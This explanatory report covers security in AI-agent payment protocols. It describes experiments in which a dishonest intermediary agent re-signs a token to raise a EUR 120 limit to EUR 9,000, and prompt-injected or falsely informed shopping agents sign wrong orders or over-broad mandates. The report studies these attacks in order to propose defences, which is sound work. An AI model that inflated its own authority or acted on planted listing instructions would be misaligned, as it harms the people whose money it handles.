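A length of 3 also permits the whole tree of nine agents with $50 each, because all nine are at the third hop and a depth limit restricts only the number of hops. The draft doesn't require the combined caps on an agent's sub-grants to stay within its own cap, so a facilitator that followed only these rules could approve all nine.

| Mechanism | What it can prove about the cleaning agent | Whether it stops copied budgets |
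|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The authorisation server lists the agents between it and Dana, if the token includes the nested entries | No |
| Macaroon | Its permission includes every restriction added along the way | No |
| Biscuit-based token | Each earlier agent signed the limits that it passed on | No |
| Smart-contract delegation | Each account signed its delegation, and the payment meets every limit in the chain | Yes, if the first limit keeps a running total |
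| Depth limit | The chain is no longer than Dana allowed | No |

### The intermediary that raised its own limit

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tested what happens when an agent in the middle of a chain is dishonest. They simulated a claim for medical costs. A client starts the claim and sends it to the patient's agent, which passes it to the hospital's agent, which then sends it to the insurer's agent. The agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents.

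In the prototype, each agent signs its requests with its own private key to show who sent them. A separate document travels along the chain to show what the patient authorised. It contains a digest of the authorisation, which includes the maximum amount, the beneficiary and the treatment. The document also lists the agents in the chain, and an HMAC protects it against changes.

The researchers tried 15 adversarial conditions, and the system rejected 14, including forged senders, altered requests, expired documents and attempts to use the same request twice. Five of the 14 each changed one field of the authorisation, such as the amount, and the same digest comparison caught all five. The researchers also repeated five of the attacks 100 times each and got the same result every time, but they caution that this doesn't estimate how well the system would detect other attacks.

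In the condition that passed, a failure of attenuation, the researchers added permission to approve reimbursements to the scope that the patient's agent gave the hospital's agent. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order and that the chain ended at the insurer, but it never compared one scope with the next. The test covered only that component. An outsider without the secret key couldn't have used the gap to get a false claim through the whole system.

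In a separate experiment, the attacker was the hospital's agent, which legitimately held the secret HMAC key. The original authorisation allowed at most EUR 120. The hospital's agent did the following:

1. It changed the maximum to EUR 9,000 and computed a new digest of the authorisation.
2. It added its own, legitimate entry to the list of agents and computed a new HMAC with the shared key.
3. It signed a new request to the insurer with its own private key.

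The request passed every check, including those in the insurer's application. Changing the amount had failed in the first series of tests because the attacker couldn't produce a matching HMAC, but this time the attacker had the key needed to produce one.

In the prototype, every component that created or checked the document had the same secret key. The hospital's agent needed the key to check the document it received, but could also use it to write a new version. A valid HMAC therefore proved only that somebody with the key had produced the document, not that the limit was still the one the patient's agent had set. If Dana's agents used this design, her data agent could change its $30 limit to $300, and the next component to check the document would accept it.

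An origin signature would prevent this. The patient's agent would sign the EUR 120 limit with a private key that only it has, and the signature would travel with the claim. The hospital's agent could check the signature with the matching public key but couldn't create a valid signature for EUR 9,000. Donno and colleagues list HDP, a format for recording a human's authorisation, among the designs that preserve the origin's authority in this way.

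Origin signatures wouldn't stop an agent from giving the next agent a broader scope than its own. The signature would be valid, and only comparing the two scopes would reveal the problem, so a system needs to check both the signature and the scopes. A signature also wouldn't stop the hospital's agent from making a false claim for EUR 100, which is within the limit.

The checks add little time or data to most purchases. The full set of protections took a median of 5.11 milliseconds per request, excluding network delays, and produced 3.87 kilobytes of data. For Dana's 1,000 records, that would add about five seconds and four megabytes. But the experiment used a fixed chain of four agents that knew one another's keys in advance. An agent that finds new suppliers and helpers as it works would first have to establish whose keys to trust.

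### AP2 stops at the first agent

Version 0.2 of AP2 describes delegation between agents as possible in principle but leaves it out of scope. It therefore defines no format for a narrower mandate that an agent signs for its sub-agent, and no rule for keeping the sub-agents' combined budgets within the original total.

Dana can avoid this by dividing the budget herself. She could sign open mandates for the main agent, the data agent and the compute agent, with payment limits of $5, $30 and $15. A seller could then link each purchase to her approval without checking a chain. But she would need to know all three agents' keys when she signs.

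The cleaning agent wouldn't have a mandate, because the data agent hires it only after the task has begun. Dana would have to sign another one, or the data agent would have to place the order on the cleaning agent's behalf. If the data agent placed the order, it would appear in the AP2 records as the buyer. The cleaning agent wouldn't appear in them, even if it had chosen both the seller and the goods.

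## Checking that a payment matches what was authorised

Even if every signature in Dana's delegation chain is genuine and every agent stays within its limit, a purchase can still be wrong. The mandate may not reflect what she wanted, the payment may not match the mandate, or the goods may not match the payment. Each possibility needs its own check:

| Check | What to compare | How the $20 purchase of records could fail |
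|---|---|---|
| Intent | Dana's request and the mandate | She wanted German companies, but the mandate covers French ones |
| Payment | The mandate and what the signed payment lets its holder do | The data firm counts the payment towards a different order |
| Delivery | The payment and the goods | The data firm delivers 600 records instead of 1,000 |

A valid signature alone is not enough to answer any of these questions. An agent misled by a seller produces the same valid signature as one that chose well. The signature also covers only some of the terms, and the wallet creates it before the seller delivers anything.

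### Misleading the agent before it signs

Agents decide what to buy by reading product listings that sellers write. A seller can hide instructions to the agent in a listing, a technique called prompt injection, or make a false claim.

In an early test of AP2, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) asked a shopping agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find basketball shoes. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the request. The test covered one request and measured only the ranking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have bought the product.

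Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, went further. They ran the sample software for AP2 version 0.2 unmodified and tried three kinds of manipulated listing:

| Content of the listing | Wrong result | Model | Success rate | What the test counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction about payment details | The agent looks up another customer's payment method | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% | Requests to the wallet |
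| Instruction about the order | An extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% | Signed orders |
| False claim about stock or a successor product | The agent picks a dearer product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% | Recommendations |

The 56% rate matters most for this check because it covers orders that were wrong but properly signed. The 73.3% rate covers recommendations, which a user could still turn down. All three rates apply to a persistent seller, since the researchers refined their wording against an undefended agent and reported the last round.

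The false claim is the hardest attack to stop because it contains no instruction that a model could learn to ignore, and the resulting order matches the listing. It worked at least some of the time on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, but only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies, which suggests that training can help.

Sellers can also influence which seller an agent chooses. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that agents picked a seller with a doctored catalogue entry up to 71.8% of the time.

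Suppose the computing company falsely tells Dana's compute agent that its $2.50-an-hour machine is unavailable and offers another at $3 an hour. Five hours then cost $15 instead of $12.50. This is exactly the maximum in her mandate, and every AP2 check passes. The mandate limits how much Dana can overpay, but she still loses $2.50.

That limit exists only if the developer sets it. The sample agent that Louck and colleagues tested handles purchases with the user present. It leaves the constraints in its mandates empty, and AP2's software reports no violation when the list of constraints is empty. A second sample agent, for purchases with the user away, restricts the payee and the amount.

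A manipulated mandate can also be too broad from the start. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a test system, built because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. A user asked for a camera costing at most $50. A change to the agent's internal instructions had already weakened the step that compares mandates with the user's request. The merchant then claimed in its terms that the purchase might need some headroom, and the agent drafted a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. The user accepted the explanation and approved the mandate. The merchant charged $80 for the same camera, and every signature was valid.

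The demonstration gave no success rate, so it shows only that such a purchase is possible. The user would also find the purchase hard to dispute, because the signed record shows that she approved up to $80. The discrepancy appears only if somebody has kept her original request. Aviv and colleagues recommend that a fixed rule outside the language model reject any ceiling above the user's own limit. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and warn the user if the mandate allows any payee.

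Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP. It records each listing when the agent displays it and compares the signed order with that record, so it can reject an added item, a changed price or a different payee. They report no false alarms from this comparison. A-VIP's only protection against false claims about stock is to ask the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products. It doesn't ask if the user has set a budget, so Dana would get no warning about the $3 machine.

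AP2 version 0.2 added defences against the reuse of old mandates, a weakness researchers had found in version 0.1. But the tests by Louck and by Aviv showed that manipulation before signing is still possible in version 0.2. Louck and colleagues told Google's vulnerability programme about the flaw that exposes other customers' payment details.

### The authority gap

A mandate that reflects Dana's wishes perfectly still has to become a payment. On a card network, the issuer can compare each payment with the limits attached to the card token. On a blockchain, only the token's contract can stop a payment, and it checks only the fields that the wallet signed. You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, call the resulting difference the authority gap. If Auth(M) is the set of outcomes that a mandate M allows, and Auth(σ) is the set of outcomes that somebody holding the signed payment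 σ can bring about, then

authority gap = Auth(σ) \ Auth(M)

The gap is everything a holder can do with the payment that the mandate doesn't allow. If the gap is empty, the signature enforces the mandate exactly.

You and colleagues divide possible violations into nine classes. Five matter most here. Suppose Dana's mandate allows one payment of $0.02 to the data firm for record A:

| Constraint | What the mandate requires | Does an ordinary x402 signature enforce it? |
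|---|---|---|
| Payee | The money goes to the data firm | Yes |
| Total | No more than $0.02 leaves the wallet | Yes |
| Expiry | The payment happens within the time window | Yes |
| Submitter | Only the chosen facilitator submits it | No |
| Order | The payment counts only for record A | No |

Suppose the data agent also orders record B for $0.02. It signs two payments with the same payer, payee and amount. The payments differ only in their random one-time numbers, which are not linked to the orders. If the data firm checks only the payee and the amount, it may accept one payment for both records. It would then earn $0.02 and spend $0.024 on model calls. The firm can prevent this by recording which one-time number arrived with which request.

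The buyer can be harmed instead, because the signed payment doesn't restrict who can submit it. If somebody else sees the payment and submits it before the facilitator does, the $0.02 still goes to the data firm, but the facilitator's attempt fails. The firm may then refuse to deliver a record that Dana has paid for.

You et al. predicted which of the nine constraints each of 12 payment configurations enforces, then tested the predictions on local copies of contract code, most of it already in use. They ran 106 combinations of configuration and violation with 300 random mandates each, and all 31,800 trials matched the predictions. Because all 300 runs of a combination always gave the same result, the evidence amounts to 106 checks of how the contracts behave.

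Some configurations leave a wider gap than x402's usual configuration does. An allowance, for example, lets another account draw the payer's money up to a limit. That account can send the money to anyone, even after the mandate has expired. If the allowance is unlimited, the total is also uncapped.

A study by You and colleagues sampled 26,653 USDC payment authorisations redeemed on Base between 4 May and 16 November 2026. In 98.7% of cases, anyone holding the signature could have submitted the payment. Registered x402 facilitators had submitted nearly all of these payments that the researchers could decode. The study measured how many payments were exposed to interference but didn't look for actual interference.

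Identical orders are also a common problem. In 20-second samples, 40.1% of payments overlapped with another that had the same payer, payee and amount. Dana's 1,000 purchases would show the same pattern.

A holder can also delay a payment until shortly before it expires. The median payment in the sample had 296 seconds left at submission, and 0.6% had more than 30 days. If Dana's main agent waits for an unanswered payment to expire before reusing the money, that may take about five minutes, or far longer if the wallet set a late expiry date.

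### What the repair costs

Closing the gap takes two changes. First, the wallet can replace the random one-time number with a digest of the mandate's terms. The data firm computes a digest from its own quote in the same way, and the two digests match only if the payment belongs to that order. This change needs no new contract. An auditor could also use the digest to connect a ledger entry with a saved order.

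Restricting who may submit the payment is harder. The standard behind x402's signed payments includes a version that only the payee can submit. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, point out that the standard recommends this version for delegated calls, but x402 requires the unrestricted one. With the restricted version, a separate facilitator can't settle directly to a seller's ordinary wallet, so the payment has to go through a contract.

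MandateLock, a contract written by You et al., accepts a payment only from the named facilitator, checks the terms and the time, and forwards the exact amount to the seller in the same transaction. In their tests, it rejected all 10,800 attempts with an altered mandate.

MandateLock uses 25% more gas (the measure of a transaction's work on the blockchain) than a payment that only the payee can submit. At November 2026 prices, the difference was $0.00018 per payment, or $0.18 for Dana's 1,000 records, and the facilitator pays it. The median payment in the sample was $0.0055, so the cost of settlement would rise from 13% to 16% of the payment's value.

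A more serious drawback is that the wallet's approval screen shows the contract's address instead of the seller's, as You et al. confirmed in MetaMask. A person who approves the payment can't see who will receive the money unless the wallet also displays the mandate behind the digest. She also has to trust the software that computes the digest. A seller can avoid the display problem by running its own receiving contract, but that is a lot of work for a firm that sells records for two cents each.

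MandateLock handles only immediate payments of an exact amount. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol, which is already in use and accounted for 0.5% of the sample, enforces the same five constraints and also supports refunds. It costs $0.00138 per payment, compared with $0.00090 for MandateLock.

### Payments from an outdated plan

A payment can match a mandate exactly and still be wrong because the principal has since changed her plan. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much money a compromised agent could misdirect in this situation.

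In one example, a finance agent has to make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves a recipient and an alternative for each payment, and lets the agent switch at most one payment to its alternative. She later decides that the 12 units should go to the alternative recipient. The payments fall due before the settlement service can verify her decision, so the agent can still make any combination of payments she originally approved.

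As a safeguard, the service can cap the total amount that goes to alternative recipients. The cap must be at least 12 units, because the payer may change the largest payment. Under that cap, the agent can send 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to each of the other three alternatives, so all 24 units go to the wrong people. If the service instead allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the agent can misdirect at most 12 + 4 = 16 units.

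No rule can do better without knowing which plan is current. The payer also approved a plan that changes only the second payment, and that plan would now send those same 16 units to the wrong recipients. In general, if up to q payments may change recipient but not amount, the most that can go to the wrong recipients under a limit of q changes is the sum of the 2q largest payments.

The advantage of limiting the number of changes over capping the amount depends on the payments. In calculations with simulated amounts, where batches had 16 to 64 payments and a quarter of them could be changed, limiting the number of changes reduced the worst-case loss by 16% to 17%. In a set of existing payment scenarios, the reduction was 2.69%. If all payments are equal, the two limits work equally well, so limiting the number of changes would have no advantage for Dana's two-cent payments. Zheng and colleagues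 tested the rule in one local setup with MetaMask's delegation software but not with AP2. A service that can verify the current plan before each payment is due avoids the risk.

### Payment without goods and goods without payment

The delivery check starts by confirming that each payment has as many deliveries as settlements, which Li and colleagues call payment–service correspondence. The seller loses if there are more deliveries than settlements, and the buyer loses if there are fewer.

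x402 makes mismatches possible because delivery takes place on the web and settlement on a blockchain. Li and colleagues tested what can go wrong with more than 25,000 payment requests. Ling and colleagues tested the official software and a live service from Thirdweb, a company that makes blockchain tools for developers.

| Constraint that failed | Result | Who loses | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
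| Only the chosen facilitator submits the payment | The payment went through, but the server refused access | Buyer | Li and colleagues |
| The payment is final before delivery | Up to a 5.18% chance of unpaid delivery with an honest facilitator | Seller | Li and colleagues |
| One payment buys one delivery | A live service delivered 248 times for one payment | Seller | Li and colleagues |
| Paid content reaches only people who paid | A common web server leaked stored copies in every test | Seller | Li and colleagues |
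| A payment applies to one product | It bought a different product at the same price in 100 of 100 attempts | Seller, which gets the price but loses control of access | Ling and colleagues |
| The buyer's money covers the final bill | 46 of 50 requests with "up-to" pricing went unpaid | Seller | Ling and colleagues |
| The facilitator can settle everything it approves | 45 of 50 requests went unpaid | Seller | Ling and colleagues |

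Most of these failures cost the seller money, because it delivers something it can't take back. The buyer can also lose money through a delay. If the facilitator times out and reports a failure while the transfer is still pending, the transfer may still complete. Dana would then have paid for a record, but the data firm would believe her payment had failed.

These were controlled tests, and nobody knows how often such losses occur in ordinary trade. The ledger doesn't record extra deliveries, so a seller would have to compare its delivery logs with its payments to find them.

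Both teams propose fixes for the flaws they found, but there is little evidence that developers have applied them. Ling and colleagues reported their findings to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. The only completed fix they describe is for the Solana blockchain, where the software now keeps a record of payments for 120 seconds to catch duplicates. They call this fix partial and propose extending the idea to blockchains such as Base. Li and colleagues also reported several of their findings to Coinbase. The submitter problem persisted, since the sample from You and colleagues runs to mid-November 2026.

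### Ways to tie payment to delivery

The simplest remedy is for the seller to follow x402's standard order and withhold the result until settlement is final. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for at least three blocks on Base for payments under $1, and at least 12 for payments above $10. At the two-second block interval they assumed, three blocks take six seconds, so a data agent that fetched 1,000 records one after another, paying less than $1 for each, would wait at least 100 minutes. Base has since shortened its interval.

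When the price depends on use, the buyer can put the maximum in escrow before the work begins. Ling and colleagues describe a contract that holds the money, pays the seller the actual cost and returns the rest. If the compute agent deposits $15 and uses the computer for three hours at $2.50 an hour, the seller gets $7.50 and the agent gets $7.50 back. This ensures that the seller gets paid, but it protects the buyer less because the seller reports the cost. A seller that claimed five hours would receive $12.50 unless the contract had independent evidence of use.

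Payment in instalments limits how much either the buyer or the seller can lose. The seller can pause an AI model's output after a fixed amount of text, collect what the buyer owes and then continue. In Ling and colleagues' prototype, an interrupted request cost the seller at most $0.001. Instalments and two other defences together added 28 milliseconds to a typical request, and none of 500 attacks succeeded. The vouchers in an MPP session work on the same principle.

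Escrow and instalments don't help if the price leaves out part of the cost. Many AI models do reasoning that the buyer never sees, and a seller may charge only for the visible answer. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the seller anywhere from $0.01 to $0.04 to produce. If the price is $0.01, the seller may bear a cost four times as high, and if it is $0.04, some buyers pay four times the cost. The best compromise is $0.02, where the seller's cost may be twice the price or the buyer may pay twice the cost. Ling and colleagues prove that every price based only on visible output involves this trade-off. The seller can avoid it by measuring and charging for the hidden work, but then the buyer needs a reason to trust the measurement.

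Two other designs, which You and colleagues mention, make the connection more direct. A402 uses special signatures and protected hardware to link a payment to the execution of a service. The Agentic Settlement Protocol holds the buyer's money in a refundable escrow. Hardware can prove that a program ran, but not that the company records it returned are accurate, so somebody has to inspect them. An escrow also needs a rule for what happens when buyer and seller disagree.

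### What each party can check

Only the buyer's side can check that the order matches Dana's intent, because the seller and the facilitator don't have her original request. Before signing, her software can compare the order with that request using rules that the language model can't change. It can also put a digest of the order into the payment. If the server reports a failed payment, the software should check the ledger before paying again. The data agent can then test the first few records and stop if they are bad.

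The data firm can recompute the digest from its own quote and record each payment's one-time number with the order. It can refuse to deliver twice for the same payment, hold the goods until settlement is final and stop web servers from storing paid content. If the buyer uses AP2, the firm can also ask for direct approval when a mandate has no constraints.

The facilitator can refuse a payment it is already processing and approve no more payments than it can settle. It can wait for the agreed number of blocks before it reports success, and report a slow transfer as pending rather than failed. It can't inspect the records, and if the one-time number is random, it can't use the signature to identify which order the payment is for.

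## Identifying the buyer and keeping records that lead to a person

When Dana's data agent pays for a record from its wallet, the data firm sees only a wallet address. To trace that address to Dana, an investigator has to connect the payment key to the agent that used it, the agent to its operator (the company that runs it), and the operator to Dana, the principal, using different evidence for each step.

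| Step | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| From the key to the running agent | The wallet provider's log, or a key locked inside one machine | Several agents share the key, or an ordinary script uses it |
| From the agent to its operator | A signature on the agent's web requests, or the hosting account | The operator uses one signature for all its customers |
| From the operator to the principal | The operator's login and billing records, or a mandate | The operator has lost or changed the records |
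| From the principal's account to a named person or firm | An identity check by a bank or wallet provider | Nobody made the check, or somebody else uses the account |

Companies often fail at the first step, identifying the buyer. *AI Identity* cites a 2026 survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that even a separate key doesn't prove which program is running, because a script can use an agent's credentials too. Some hosting software checks a program before giving it a credential, for example by comparing it with a registered copy. But the credential remains valid if a malicious listing later takes control of Dana's data agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the key in hardware and tying every action to a credential and the person who authorised it.

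### How many agents sign their requests

An agent can prove who operates it by signing its web requests. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes the main protocol for this, which an IETF working group adopted on 1 September 2026. The operator publishes a public key on its web domain, and websites use the key to check the agent's signature on each request.

The signature must cover the domain of the site the agent is contacting, but the rest of the address is optional. It covers the body of a request, which might contain an order, only if the agent adds a digest of the body. If somebody steals the private key, the operator can remove the public key from its domain, but each website will accept signatures made with the stolen key until it next refreshes its copy of the public key.

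*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only one of 30 deployed agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. For 21 agents, the index found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections.

That count is now out of date. By September 2026, Google was signing some of its agent's requests, and Amazon's AgentCore was signing browser traffic, according to Rijo. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for AGI Agent* lists another agent, which makes purchases for users and publishes its signing keys. The current share of agents that sign is unknown, because nobody has counted those that still don't.

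A signature may also identify the service running an agent rather than the customer responsible for it. AgentCore signs with the service's own key, although Amazon plans separate keys for each customer. If Dana's data agent ran on AgentCore, its signature would lead the data firm to Amazon, which would have to look up the customer.

Operators who honestly identify their agents can lose access to websites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that a program that identified itself as AI lost access to between a fifth and a quarter of the sites that served it when it posed as a browser. Most of those sites admitted Anthropic's page-fetching program. The paper recommends signed requests so that small operators can prove who they are too, though a website can still turn away an agent it has identified.

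The website needs more than the operator's name to reach the principal. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that a card network can link the cardholder's identity to an agent's purchase. For other traffic, Cloudflare offers a Hashed User ID, which lets a site block one abusive account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare also announced a coalition in November to develop standards for proving whom an agent works for, but had not named the members.

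### Know your agent, or know your customer

Banks have to verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". "Know your agent" schemes apply the same idea to software. A company such as Vouched assesses an agent and gives it a credential to show sellers.

*AI Identity* objects that an assessment at enrolment can soon be out of date, because an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and history. It also objects that the credential doesn't constrain the agents that the assessed agent hires. If Dana's data agent had a credential, it could still hire a cleaning agent that nobody had assessed. The schemes are more useful for recording who operates an agent than for predicting what it will do.

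Agents can also register on a blockchain. ERC-8004, a draft standard, defines a register of agents' identities and reputations. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* that such registers tie an identity to a key or a web address but don't stop anyone from creating more identities. A seller that cheats Dana could register again under a new name. Some systems weight each participant's influence by the money it has deposited, so splitting a deposit among ten identities doesn't increase the depositor's influence. This makes false identities less useful but doesn't show who owns them.

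Identity checks on the money are therefore more likely to lead to a person. Gong contrasts regulated finance, where an agent can't become a counterparty until an institution has completed customer checks, with blockchain finance, where software can control a wallet without an account in anyone's name. The difference is in how somebody opened and funded the wallet.

The wallets that Cloudflare announced in August 2026 show how a check could work. A user funds an account by bank transfer, and Cloudflare converts the money into stablecoins, according to Fortune (2026). The user can create virtual wallets for agents, each with an API key and a spending limit. An investigator could follow a payment from the virtual wallet to the account and then to the bank, which knows its customer. However, Cloudflare's documentation describes the wallets in the future tense and lists only name reservation as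 available.

Sellers of computing time learn a customer's name if she opens an account, but she can pay from a crypto wallet without opening one. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers, including those who buy through foreign resellers. The rule would not require providers to identify the agent that placed an order or the task it was for.

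### When an agent pays for its own hosting

An agent that earns money could pay for the computer it runs on, so that no person needs to fund it again. The data firm's selling agent is already close to this. It could pay $3 for its own hosting out of the $8 left from Dana's order and still have $5.

The firm would remain its principal, because the money is the firm's revenue.

An agent's purchases are hard to trace to a person when its owner is unknown. Suppose somebody opens a wallet without an identity check, puts $50 of stablecoins in it, starts a selling agent and never touches either again. The agent's later payments all come from its own sales, so they don't lead to that person. An investigator has to look for whoever made the first deposit, opened the hosting account or receives any profit. Payments that mix many customers' money could hide who made that deposit.

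The companies that supply the server and the model could stop such an agent by refusing to serve it, but neither is its principal, because they didn't give it the task and don't own its money.

Some agents that appear independent have a known person behind them. Andy Ayrey built and ran Truth Terminal, a chatbot that received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024. The money was a gift rather than income from sales, so Truth Terminal is only a partial example of a self-funding agent. But anyone trying to find out who had set it up, who had funded it and who could switch it off had names to start with.

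### What to record at each hop

Identifying Dana isn't enough to show that she authorised a particular payment. For that, an auditor needs a record that connects the payment to her task. Eight fields cover the essentials. Here they are for the purchase of the 417th record, with separate entries for the two delegations that led to it:

| Field | Dana to main agent | Main agent to data agent | Purchase of one record |
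|---|---|---|---|
| Task | T1: write the report | T2: get company records | T3: fetch record 417 |
| Parent task | None | T1 | T2 |
| Grant | G1, which Dana approved | G2, which the main agent issued under G1 | G2 |
| Limit | $50 | $30 | $21.68 left before this purchase |
| Payee | Not yet known | Any seller of company data | The data firm's wallet |
| Price | – | – | $0.02 |
| Receipt | – | – | Transaction number and the firm's receipt |
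| Outcome | Report finished; $17.50 unspent | 1,000 records received; $10 unspent | Record received; all fields present |

An auditor can follow the parent tasks from T3 to T2 to T1, and the first grant leads to Dana's approval. Each entry also needs a time and the identity of the agent that made it. The system should write the entry for a purchase before the agent pays and add the outcome afterwards, because an interrupted payment may otherwise leave no trace.

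Leaving one field out of a log can make a rule impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* proves this for rules that a program can apply mechanically. If the log contains all 1,000 payments but not the data agent's spending limit, an auditor can add up the $20 spent but can't tell whether it was allowed, and more payment entries wouldn't help.

The log should also record failed attempts. Suppose a rule blocks an order for 2,000 records and the agent then places two orders for 1,000. A log of only completed purchases would show two ordinary orders and no sign of an attempt to get around the rule.

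An auditor also has to know that nobody has changed the log. *Auditable Agents* grades this protection from 0 to 3:

- At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- At level 1, the system allows new entries but no deletions or reordering.
- At level 2, each entry contains a digest of the one before it, so changing one breaks the links that follow.
- At level 3, the system also signs the entries, and an outsider can check them without trusting the system that stores them.

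Signing an old log protects it only from later changes, and somebody may already have changed it. In the paper, the researchers tested their own tool, which checked each action before it ran and wrote a protected record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, which would add about eight seconds to Dana's 1,000 purchases. The tool recorded the agent that acted but only part of the chain above it.

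### HDP's signed history

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) is meant to carry that missing part of the chain from agent to agent. It builds on an idea that *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) set out earlier, a signed credential that combines a user's details with an agent's identity and permissions. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes a token that starts with a person's approval and gains an entry at each delegation. For Dana's records, it would work as follows:

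1. Dana approves the task. An issuer, such as the company that supplies her agents, creates a token with an identifier for her, the purpose, the permitted tools, a session number, an expiry time and, if she wants one, a maximum number of hops. The issuer signs it.
2. The main agent adds entry 1, with its identifier, the time and a short summary of what it is about to do.
3. The data agent adds entry 2. The signature on each entry covers the issuer's first signature and all the earlier entries.
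4. Whoever receives the token checks its version, expiry time, first signature, numbering, entry signatures, length and session number.

The recipient can do all this without contacting a server, using only the issuer's public key, the session number and the time. Dalugoda estimates that checking ten hops takes less than two milliseconds. But a seller that the data agent has just discovered wouldn't have the session number from an independent source, so the last check works best among agents that already belong to one system.

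HDP records Dana's limits but doesn't enforce them. The format has no field for a sum of money, so her $50 would have to go into the free-text purpose, and the data agent's $30 into a summary. If the data agent spent $40, the token would still pass every check, so other software has to compare the spending with the text.

The chain of signatures in the current version also doesn't prove that the named agent made each hop. The issuer signs every entry with its own key, so an entry shows only that the issuer recorded the hop. If the issuer gave its agents copies of the key so that they could sign for themselves, any of them could rewrite Dana's approval, much as the hospital's agent did in the NTNU experiment. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version.

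Somebody could also delete the last entry without breaking any signature, a weakness in the design that Dalugoda doesn't discuss. Changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the later signatures, but no signature follows the last entry. If the data agent hired a cleaning agent and somebody deleted that final entry, the shorter token would still be valid, and an auditor would need the issuer's own copy to notice.

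HDP also provides no way to check whether a summary is true. A manipulated agent could write "buy company records" and order something else. Because the issuer signs for Dana, the token is only as reliable as the issuer's evidence that she approved. An AP2 mandate signed by the agent's supplier has the same weakness.

### AP2's receipts in a dispute

AP2 produces stronger evidence about a single purchase. For the computer rental, the computing company signs a receipt for the checkout mandate, and the payment processor signs one for the payment mandate. In a dispute, the two mandates and two receipts are checked together as follows:

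1. Verify the signatures on the checkout mandate and any conditions that Dana set.
2. Compute the digest of the order again and compare it with the one in the mandate.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to this checkout mandate.
4. Confirm that the payment mandate belongs to the same order.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to this payment mandate.

If every check succeeds, the documents show what order the company offered, what terms the agent accepted and whether the processor accepted the payment. They would settle a dispute over whether the price was $12.50 or $14, but not one over whether the computer ever started, because the company issues its receipt when it decides on the mandate, not when it delivers.

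Someone also has to keep the documents. The shopping agent and the merchant can each supply the checkout mandate and its receipt. If Dana's agent has deleted its copies, she can get them only from the merchant she is in dispute with. AP2 leaves others to decide how long the documents are stored and how they are retrieved, although it suggests that a future version could let parties request the checkout mandate by its transaction number. Dana should therefore store copies outside the agent.

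### Measuring how much of the chain survives

The two measures from *Auditable Agents*, the share of fully traceable actions and the average depth of tracing, have exact definitions. For an action s, let ρ(s) be the full chain from the agent that acted back to the principal. Let ρ̂(s) be the longest unbroken part that an auditor can recover, starting from the agent that acted. For N actions,

attribution completeness = (number of actions where |ρ̂(s)| = |ρ(s)|) / N

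attribution chain depth = (sum of |ρ̂(s)| over all actions) / N

Suppose the data agent buys the records in one $20 order, the compute agent rents its computer for $12.50, and the cleaning agent spends $4 on address checks:

| Action | Full chain | What the log contains | Members recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, $20 | Data agent, main agent, Dana | Everything | 3 of 3 |
| Computer, $12.50 | Compute agent, main agent, Dana | Only the compute agent | 1 of 3 |
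| Address checks, $4 | Cleaning agent, data agent, main agent, Dana | The cleaning and data agents | 2 of 4 |

Completeness is 1/3, and average depth is (3 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 2. If the log listed the compute agent and Dana but not the main agent, the rental would still score 1, because the count stops at the first gap.

Both measures count actions, so many small payments can make a log with a serious gap seem nearly complete. If the data agent buys its 1,000 records one at a time, completeness rises to 1,000 out of 1,002, or 99.8%, although the log is no better. An auditor can still trace only $20 of the $36.50 spent, or 55%. Auditors should therefore report both the share of payments and the share of spending that they can trace.

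### Can anyone prove who authorised the third hop?

The finding in *AI Identity* that no deployed protocol can prove this dates from April 2026. Work published before and after that date meets parts of the requirement:

| System | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| HDP | Public software that records each delegation | Signatures from the agents themselves |
| MetaMask's delegation contracts | A signature from each account in the chain | Proof of who controls the first account |
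| AP2 version 0.2 | Signed consent for one agent's purchase | A format for passing a mandate to another agent |
| *Agent Authenticator* | Mandates that a person signs with a protected key | Deployment; it is a design |
| Cloudflare's coalition | A plan for standards on whom an agent represents | A finished standard |

None of these refutes the claim, but MetaMask's contracts come close. Someone would still have to show that the first key in the chain belonged to Dana and that she used it herself. An identity check and a reliable approval screen can provide that evidence, but adding signatures to the chain can't.

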